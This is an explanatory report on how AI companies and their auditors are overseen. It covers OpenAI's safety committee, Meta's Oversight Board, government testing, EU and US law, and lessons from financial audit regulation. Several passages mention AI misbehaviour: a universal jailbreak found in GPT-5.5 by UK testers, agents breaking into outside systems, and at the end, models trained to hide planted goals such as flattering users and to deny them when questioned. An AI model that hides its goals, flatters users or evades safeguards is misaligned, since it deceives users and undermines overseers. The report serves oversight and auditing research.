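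## Which bodies can compel an AI company to answer?

METR could investigate the Hugging Face hack only because OpenAI agreed to give it access. Other bodies have some power to demand answers, but in several cases that power comes from the company's own promise. The table lists the main bodies, roughly from the weakest legal backing to the strongest.

| Body | Where its power comes from | If the company refuses |
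|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's promise | Bad publicity |
| Auditors under the White House accord | A signed pledge | Bad publicity |
| Government testing institutes | Agreements with the companies | No penalty for refusing, though a government can apply pressure in other ways |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI's own rules, backed by an agreement with California | California can go to court |
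| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | State law | The company breaks the law |
| European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Legislative committees | Power to summon people and papers | Contempt proceedings, which are slow and rare |
| Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission | Federal law | A court order, then penalties for defying the court |

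### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power over the company than any of its outside assessors. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. In October 2025 California's attorney general, who supervises charities, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. Delaware's attorney general also took part in the negotiations, according to Fortune (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

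OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes under it go to a San Francisco court. The attorney general could therefore sue if OpenAI stripped the committee of its powers, but no court can make the committee use them. The agreement also requires only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board, so other committee members may sit on the board they are supposed to check.

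Outsiders know little about how the committee has behaved, including how hard it has pressed OpenAI in private. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the committee had the final say on releasing the model Astra in September 2026, and that Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's security incidents.

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the committee that month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is a good standard, and the committee would struggle to meet it without publishing more about its own decisions.

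### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has been running for much longer. Meta, then called Facebook, announced it in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and criticism of its role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Since October 2020, the board has reviewed Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Judging a post takes far less technical access than judging an AI model, but the board's record shows what happens when a company designs and pays for its own overseer.

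Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. It doesn't have to follow the board's policy recommendations, but it has promised to answer each one publicly within 60 days. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its own first five years, reports that Meta has kept both promises.

In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. So few rulings can't do much for Meta's billions of users unless Meta also changes its rules, which makes the recommendations more important. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the status of the recommendations it had made since 2021:

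| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta partly carried it out | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this, or already did, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reworded it | 26 |

The table shows that published information confirms Meta carried out, at least in part, 107 of the board's 317 recommendations, or about a third. The board's five-year review claims that Meta "has implemented 75%" of them, but getting near that figure requires adding the recommendations Meta was still working on and those for which it had published no proof. Writing for Meta, Turner (2026) counts replies instead, reporting in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by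 the end of 2025.

Some of the changes were substantial. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous people, and the word led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule, the board's data team found that the daily number of posts containing the word and viewed more than 50,000 times rose by 19.5%. The team only compared figures from before and after the change, so events in the Middle East may explain some of the increase.

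When Meta doesn't comply, its Oversight Board can only complain. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards worked. The Oversight Board (2026) complained in October that Meta still hadn't done so. By then Meta had wrongly removed an account belonging to the American protest movement No Kings, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election.

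Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes. In 2024 it added $30 million, enough to last through 2027. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, board co-chair Carozza announced that Meta had extended this through 2028. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the amount significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts for the next two years, and told members that it might pay nothing after that. Meta has also been sending the board fewer cases. The trust protects the board between renewals, but a company that wants less scrutiny can reduce or end the funding at the next renewal.

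It is hard to tell whether this has made the board timid. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* criticises it for saying nothing in 2025 about a series of scandals, including Meta's rulebook for its chatbots. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, told Platformer that the funding "limits their willingness to push back". Carozza offered a different explanation, that members had acted too much like judges and waited for cases to reach them. The board's October 2026 statement is some evidence for that explanation, because the co-chairs criticised Meta outside any ruling, in a year when Meta was cutting their budget.

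Klonick gave Meta's Oversight Board a C but still thought it had been worth creating. Douek (2024) is also critical in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, but credits the board with meaningful independence and with revealing processes that Meta had kept hidden. No other platform has joined the board or built anything similar.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

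1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

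This structure is sensible, and a company that followed it conscientiously would probably be safer. The second layer could catch a badly isolated test before an outsider heard of it. But the reports all ultimately go to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public or the government what the auditor found.

The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty. President Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. According to the text, legislators might one day turn the measures into law.

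The pledge has had some effect. OpenAI presented its four pilots as meeting its commitments, and in December the companies accepted a date for hiring auditors. Signing in public also creates a small legal risk, because American law bans deceptive business practices. A company that told customers it had all four layers when it didn't might have to answer to a regulator. Nobody has tested this, and "independent" is vague enough that a company's lawyers could dispute what it means.

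### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models before release, with the companies' consent. In 2026, its experts tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and in six hours found a universal jailbreak, a method that got round the model's safeguards for every kind of forbidden request they tried. This mattered because the institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model it had tested on individual hacking tasks.

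OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do. Transformer accepts that the safeguards may have been good enough, but objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

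The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release.

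The White House went through the framework with companies on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them. Forlini (2026) reported that day, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that officials had no plans to publish it. They were still refusing to do so in early November, according to The Information. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on a personal blog, describes even the threshold for testing as classified. If that is right, a small developer may not know whether its next model would qualify for testing.

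The framework is legally voluntary, but companies have reason to doubt that they are free to ignore an invitation to submit their next model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic resumed selling them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

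A formal licensing system would have published criteria and a way to appeal. Here the public can't tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics fear the government is quietly choosing who gets a head start. Keeping the test questions secret is justified, since the details of a hacking test could help hackers, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules about who must take the test and what happens if they fail.

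### Duties in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework. This document explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A company that refuses, or that breaks the incident-reporting rules, can be fined up to $1 million per violation in California, and New York has the same limit for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these companies. Their lawyers would probably still advise them to comply, because openly breaking the law also worries investors and customers.

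Illinois has gone further than either state with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Once the audits start in 2028, a company that turned auditors away would be breaking the law, whereas in the autumn of 2026 every evaluator needed an invitation.

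The law may achieve less if auditors can judge companies only by the companies' own policies, as under a different Illinois bill that AVERI endorsed in the spring. The start date is also a problem because, at the current pace of AI development, the models that auditors examine in 2028 may have little in common with those that legislators had in mind in 2026. But auditors are scarce, and the delay gives the profession time to train more.

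The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Under Articles 91 to 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and access to source code from the developer of a general-purpose model, and it can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or take it off the European market. A developer that refuses a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026.

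Regular outside checks come mainly from the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

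A developer can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025. It must then show in some other way that it complies with the act, and the Commission can still demand documents and access. This makes the code a better voluntary scheme than the White House accord, because a company that doesn't sign is still subject to the act.

### Legislatures and agencies

Anthropic could turn down Liam Byrne's request for METR's full report because Byrne had only asked. Committees of the British House of Commons can formally summon people and demand papers, but Parliament has little means of punishing anyone who refuses, and last fined someone in 1666. A committee could summon an Anthropic manager who works in Britain, but would struggle to obtain documents held in San Francisco.

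An earlier case shows that persistence can help. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to testify to a Commons committee investigating disinformation, and he never did. But the committee learned that the founder of Six4Three, an American software company suing Facebook, was visiting London with internal Facebook emails obtained through the lawsuit. It ordered him to hand them over and published about 250 pages of material that Facebook had fought to keep sealed.

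The US Congress has stronger powers, and nearly all the companies are within its reach. Sam Altman could skip September's Senate hearing because the subcommittee had only invited him, whereas a subpoena would have obliged him to attend. Defying a subpoena is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. It prosecuted Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, who served four months in 2024, and declined to prosecute Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff. This discretion makes the threat weaker when the witness has friends in the administration. The majority party normally controls subpoenas, so the twenty House Democrats who wrote to Altman about whistleblowers could not compel him to answer.

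Agencies can issue subpoenas without a vote. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and change how the company designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

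A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel such a demand. If it loses and still refuses, the commission can seek a federal court order, and a company that defies the order risks mounting fines for contempt. The FTC's questions are therefore much harder to avoid than METR's. State prosecutors have similar tools. Transformer reports that Florida sent OpenAI criminal subpoenas after a gunman used ChatGPT to plan a shooting at Florida State University.

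However, the FTC's mandate is narrower than its powers. It is investigating unfair or deceptive practices, so it can more easily ask whether Anthropic misled customers about its safeguards than whether Anthropic should have trained a model at all. The law also keeps most of what the FTC collects confidential, so the public may learn nothing unless the commission sues, settles or publishes a report.

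Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* proposes giving every federal agency similar authority.

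The same paper points out a limit of ordinary subpoenas: they cover only information that already exists. A company that never tested whether its model deceives users has no results to hand over, and may prefer not to have any. The paper therefore proposes letting agencies order a company to run an experiment on its own systems and report the result. For the most dangerous systems, or for companies caught cheating, agencies could demand everything needed to reproduce the training. The paper also proposes sanctions on individual executives, who may worry more about their own careers than about a fine their company can easily pay.

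### Political overseers and toothless ones

Many people in the AI industry distrust state overseers because governments have interests of their own, and events in 2026 gave them good reason. Transformer reported in the spring that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while the National Security Agency was reportedly using one of Anthropic's models. Transformer also reported that a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher was about to become director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation when the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. The department may have had good reasons, but an office whose leader the administration can replace so easily will find it hard to deliver unwelcome news. The FTC also has less protection from the administration than it once did, since Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March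 2025.

Governments can also be too friendly to AI companies. Transformer cites reports that technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic spent more than four times as much as it had a year earlier. Lobbying doesn't prove capture, and Anthropic has lobbied for some safety laws. But a government that sees these companies as national champions may go easy on them even without much lobbying.

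Private overseers can fail with less public notice. Meta could weaken its Oversight Board without abolishing it, by sending it fewer cases and less money. The accord's auditors could be weakened in the same way, and the public would have no right to know.

The two worries call for different remedies, and both can be acted on. Much of what went wrong in Washington came from officials using discretion without published rules. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". An agency with written criteria could still be biased, but a company treated unfairly could show a judge which rule the agency had misapplied. Anthropic had little chance to do that in June. A year-long appeal is also of limited use to a company whose model will be out of date in six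 months.

In the EU and Illinois, legislators require AI companies to submit to examination, and independent specialists can carry it out. This seems better than relying on either group alone. A politician who wanted to protect a favoured company would have to change the law or pressure the specialists, and either would be easier to notice than an unpublished decision. Several governments can also use this arrangement at once. A federal administration that lost interest in AI safety couldn't cancel an Illinois audit on its own, though Congress could override the state's law, and some of its members have been trying to write a bill that would.

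## Who checks the auditors?

Illinois won't require audits of frontier AI developers until 2028, but two older laws already make companies hire independent auditors to examine their algorithms. One covers hiring software in New York City, and the other covers large online platforms in the European Union. Both have been in force long enough for outsiders to study the results, which suggest that requiring an audit achieves little unless somebody also checks that it happened and was done well.

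### New York's missing audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law applies to employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

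impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the software recommends 40% of male candidates and 30% of female ones, the ratio for women is 0.75. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the employer doesn't have to do anything about a low ratio. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

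For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check whether 391 employers had posted the documents the law requires. Only 18 employers, or about 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates.

This doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law, since some probably didn't use such software. Others may have used it and decided they were exempt, because the city's rules cover only software whose output outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgment. An employer can say that its recruiters make the decisions, and nobody outside can tell whether they just follow the score. A website with no audit looks the same in all these cases, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers with embarrassing ratios have good reason to decide they are exempt. Publishing the ratio might invite a discrimination lawsuit, whereas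 fines start at $500, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and it has powers that students lack. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its work. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

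Officials could learn more from an employer's silence if the city required every large employer to state each year whether it uses such software and, if it claims an exemption, why. They could then punish false statements. California's and New York's frontier AI laws partly avoid this problem because they use revenue, which is hard to dispute, to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. But a developer could still decide for itself that a particular internal model falls outside an audit.

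### Europe's platform audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes strict independence rules. Auditors can't have sold the company other services in the previous year, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. The company must give them access to its data, systems, premises and staff. These auditors therefore have a legal right to much of the access that METR and Transluce have to negotiate for.

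The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. EY audited ten of the services, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Deloitte audited four and KPMG three. X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose a smaller specialist, Holistic AI.

For each legal obligation, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who doesn't have enough evidence can decline to reach a conclusion, which is called a disclaimer.

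This system's overall grades are not very informative, so readers have to look at the results for individual obligations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion in the second round, although auditors reached a positive conclusion on 79% of individual obligations and a negative one on only 6%. Even a very careful platform, with 70 obligations and an independent 99% chance of passing each one, would fail overall about half the time, because its chance of passing all of them is 0.99^70, or about 50%.

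Those results are hard to compare too. KPMG counts negative overall opinions for 84% of the first-round audits, while Zornetta lists outright failures at only eight of the 19 services, presumably because they classify the auditors' wording differently. Wikipedia passed everything in the first round but had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second, even though its auditor was the same. Part of the change may be because the auditor grades whole articles of the law, so one failure counts against several obligations.

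### What the platform auditors avoided

The most serious criticism is that auditors chose not to examine important obligations. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY and KPMG had skipped ones that the European Commission was already investigating, saying the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access wasn't the reason. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, thinks the auditors feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

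Auditors also let companies define the standard they are judged by. When EY audited Facebook, it copied out the text of the law and added Facebook's own definitions of vague terms such as "promptly" where they existed. Holznagel found no case in which EY challenged one of these definitions. EY also declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, which create many of the risks the law is supposed to address.

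Candid auditors could make their clients look worse. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. KPMG admitted that it couldn't establish whether TikTok's controls over recommendations had worked throughout the year, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY said it had validated YouTube's method of telling children from adults but published no accuracy figures, and gave YouTube a positive conclusion. A reader comparing only these conclusions would have favoured YouTube, even though its auditor had explained less. The comparison used only the public versions of the audits, so EY may have had better evidence than it showed.

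X then showed how easily a company can replace a critical auditor. FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the second round. X may have had reasons other than the criticism for changing auditors. But BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors not to judge matters under investigation, and it followed that advice, so the public got no opinion to replace FTI's critical one.

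American rules on financial audits offer a partial remedy. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor. The old auditor must then state in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. AI companies could easily commit to the same process when they change evaluators.

The Commission seems to have said little in public about the quality of the audits, and Albert noted in December 2025 that it had not addressed the skipped obligations. But its own investigations provide an indirect check. FTI, the toughest of the first auditors, concluded that X was giving researchers the access to public data that the law requires. This contradicted the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission later fined X partly for obstructing such research.

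### How the accounting board works

The United States has an agency whose main job is to find bad audits. Before the Enron scandal, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another's work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to do it instead. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a levy, so it doesn't depend on fees from the auditors it inspects. It works in five steps:

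1. Registration: a firm must register before it can audit a company listed in the United States.
2. Standards: the board writes rules on how to plan an audit and what evidence to gather.
3. Inspection: each year, inspectors examine a sample of completed audits at every firm with more than 100 listed clients. They visit smaller firms at least once every three years.
4. Publication: the board publishes a report on each firm.
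5. Sanctions: the board can fine a firm or an individual accountant, or bar them from auditing listed companies.

The best-known figure in these reports is the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still have been correct. The table gives the rates that Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

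| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly choose the riskiest audits, so these rates don't describe all of a firm's work. Clients can still use them to compare firms, which nobody can do with AI evaluators.

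There is decent evidence that inspections improve auditing. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those in countries that kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business or had weak financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Those countries may have differed in other ways, but the study suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more willing to report problems.

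### Where the accounting board falls short

Much of the board's work is secret. It keeps disciplinary cases confidential until they are over, as Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* explains. It also withholds its criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year. A firm can privately challenge a draft report, first with the board and then with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the public sees only the final version.

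Firms can also cheat on inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included altering past audit work after its staff obtained leaked information about which audits the board would inspect. Some of those involved had worked for the board.

Inspectors are often better at finding bad work than at stopping it. After more than a decade of inspecting audits of brokerage firms, the board still found faults in 66% of those it examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

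Politicians can weaken the board too. Under President Trump, the SEC replaced all but one of its members and cut its budget. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that this may explain why the four largest firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year. The board published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement, but it didn't publish one this time. It also approved the four reports over nine weeks rather than on one day, which might mean some firms got findings removed.

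The post calls this speculation, and there are innocent explanations. EY attributes its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The four firms' combined rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8% is less unusual than it looks next to the previous few years. But because the process is secret, the published figure would look the same whether the firms had improved or had received a political favour.

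### Building an equivalent for AI

Raji and colleagues proposed an audit oversight board for AI in 2022. It would accredit auditors, hold them to common standards and help them get access. Unlike the PCAOB, which oversees firms that companies hire, the board would also support outsiders whom no company would choose, such as academics and campaigners. As of December 2026, no government seems to have created one.

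In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a public accreditation scheme with an "auditor of auditors" to inspect auditors' work, but it has not been implemented either.

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is the furthest along, since Transluce will use it to report on its OpenAI pilot. But evaluators report on their own compliance with it. Governments have also begun to offer guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* for outside evaluators.

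| What the accounting board does | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registers auditors | None; each company decides who is qualified |
| Sets standards | AEF-1 and government guidance, both voluntary |
| Inspects completed audits | None; outsiders can only read the published reports |
| Publishes deficiency rates | None |
| Punishes bad auditors | Loss of reputation, donors or clients |

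Copying the PCAOB's inspections would be difficult. Its inspectors can read an auditor's working papers, but much of the evidence in an AI audit stays on the AI company's computers or is covered by a confidentiality agreement. An inspector reviewing METR's work on Anthropic might therefore need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. Evaluators could fix this with contracts that require the company to preserve all the evidence the evaluators relied on and let an accredited inspector see it.

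There are also too few AI audits to produce useful deficiency rates. If inspectors find serious faults in three of 64 audits, the firm's true rate is probably between 1% and 13%. If they find faults in one of five, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 72%. For the next few years, inspectors of AI audits would do better to publish a detailed account of each audit they examine than a percentage.

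### Lawsuits, second teams and track records

Investors can sue a financial auditor who negligently or dishonestly approves false accounts, and regulators can punish the auditor's firm. After the Wirecard fraud, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients in the country for two years. The ban probably hurt EY far more than the fine.

Liability gives auditors a reason to be thorough, but it can also make them say less, as the skipped obligations in Europe suggest. Liability would be especially risky for AI evaluators, since a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could never pay for a catastrophe it had failed to predict. Lawmakers could hold evaluators liable for inventing evidence or for reckless work, cap the damages, and protect honest judgments that turn out to be wrong. They should also treat an unjustified refusal to give an opinion as a failure,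 because otherwise evaluators could avoid liability most safely by giving no opinion.

A second team can help to estimate how much the first one missed. Suppose that two teams examine the same company separately. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 faults appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the faults there are. This suggests a total of 20:

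estimated total = (first team's faults × second team's faults) / faults found by both

Together the teams found 16 different faults, so they probably missed about four. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because both teams will probably miss a fault that a company has hidden well. The estimate is therefore usually too low. But if the two lists barely overlap, that is strong evidence that neither team looked hard enough.

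Redoing a whole audit would be expensive. An overseer could instead pick one question at random from each audit, such as whether a company's monitors catch certain kinds of misbehaviour, and have a second team answer it from scratch.

Publishing auditors' track records is a cheaper check. Since 2017 American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each listed company's audit, so an investor can check whether that person approved other accounts that later proved wrong. AI evaluators could similarly publish a list of their past conclusions and what happened afterwards. A forecast that a company's agents will not break into an outside system within six months is much easier to score than "the risk of catastrophe is very low", because the absence of a catastrophe would prove almost nothing.

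Outsiders can do some of this work if the reports are public. With the third round of European audits, Tech Policy Press has put the platforms' reports in a searchable library (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Anyone can now check whether an auditor has repeated last year's criticism or quietly dropped it.

### Who checks the last checker?

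Overseers can check one another in a circle, so checking the auditors doesn't require an endless chain of overseers. If oversight had to form a pyramid, each overseer would presumably need another above it, and nobody would check the body at the top.

The SEC supervises the PCAOB, and Congress can question both. CLS Blue Sky Blog recommends that companies ask their auditors which criticisms in a draft inspection report were missing from the final version. In New York, students and the state comptroller exposed the weakness of a city law, and voters can replace the comptroller.

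A journalist asked the European Commission for X's risk assessment, and the Commission refused. It later argued that secrecy had protected the independent audit of X, which was still under way. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, was not convinced. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that she criticised the Commission for refusing without assessing the document individually. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to publish anything, but she answers to the European Parliament, which can put political pressure on the Commission.

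Having overseers check one another works only if they can fail independently. Suppose each of three overseers has a 30% chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3%. If the second and third only read the first one's report, the chance is still close to 30%. The PCAOB is similarly vulnerable because the SEC appoints its members, approves its budget and hears appeals against its findings, so an administration that controls the SEC can weaken all three protections at once.

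A circle of AI overseers would have the same weakness if everyone in it relied on evidence the company had selected. An accreditor who inspected METR's files would learn whether METR had reasoned well, but not whether Anthropic had left something out. At least one member therefore needs its own way to get evidence, such as a subpoena or a protected channel for whistleblowers.

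## Can AI systems do the overseeing?

An overseer who obtains a company's records still has to read them. When Anthropic searched for further security incidents in August 2026, it had about 481 million transcripts to check. A person reading one a minute would need about 4,000 working years, and many transcripts take far longer than a minute to read. The record of one AI agent's work can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. The UK's AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its own recent tests, each dozens of pages long. At 30 pages each, they would total more than 190,000 pages.

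Only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, so overseers will have to leave most of the reading of transcripts to AI. They can measure an AI reader's accuracy more easily than a person's. They can plant faults in a set of transcripts and count how many the AI finds. They can then change its instructions and test a fresh copy on the same set, whereas a human auditor would remember the answers. The continuous monitoring in AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits would probably be impossible without AI readers. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies provide a much weaker check than a thousand independent auditors.

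### Testing other models

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a trial in which human teams had to find a goal planted in a model. Other researchers have since given AI agents similar tasks. An agent questions the model, forms a theory about what is wrong, tests that theory and writes a report.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest set of such puzzles, *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 bad habits, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools.

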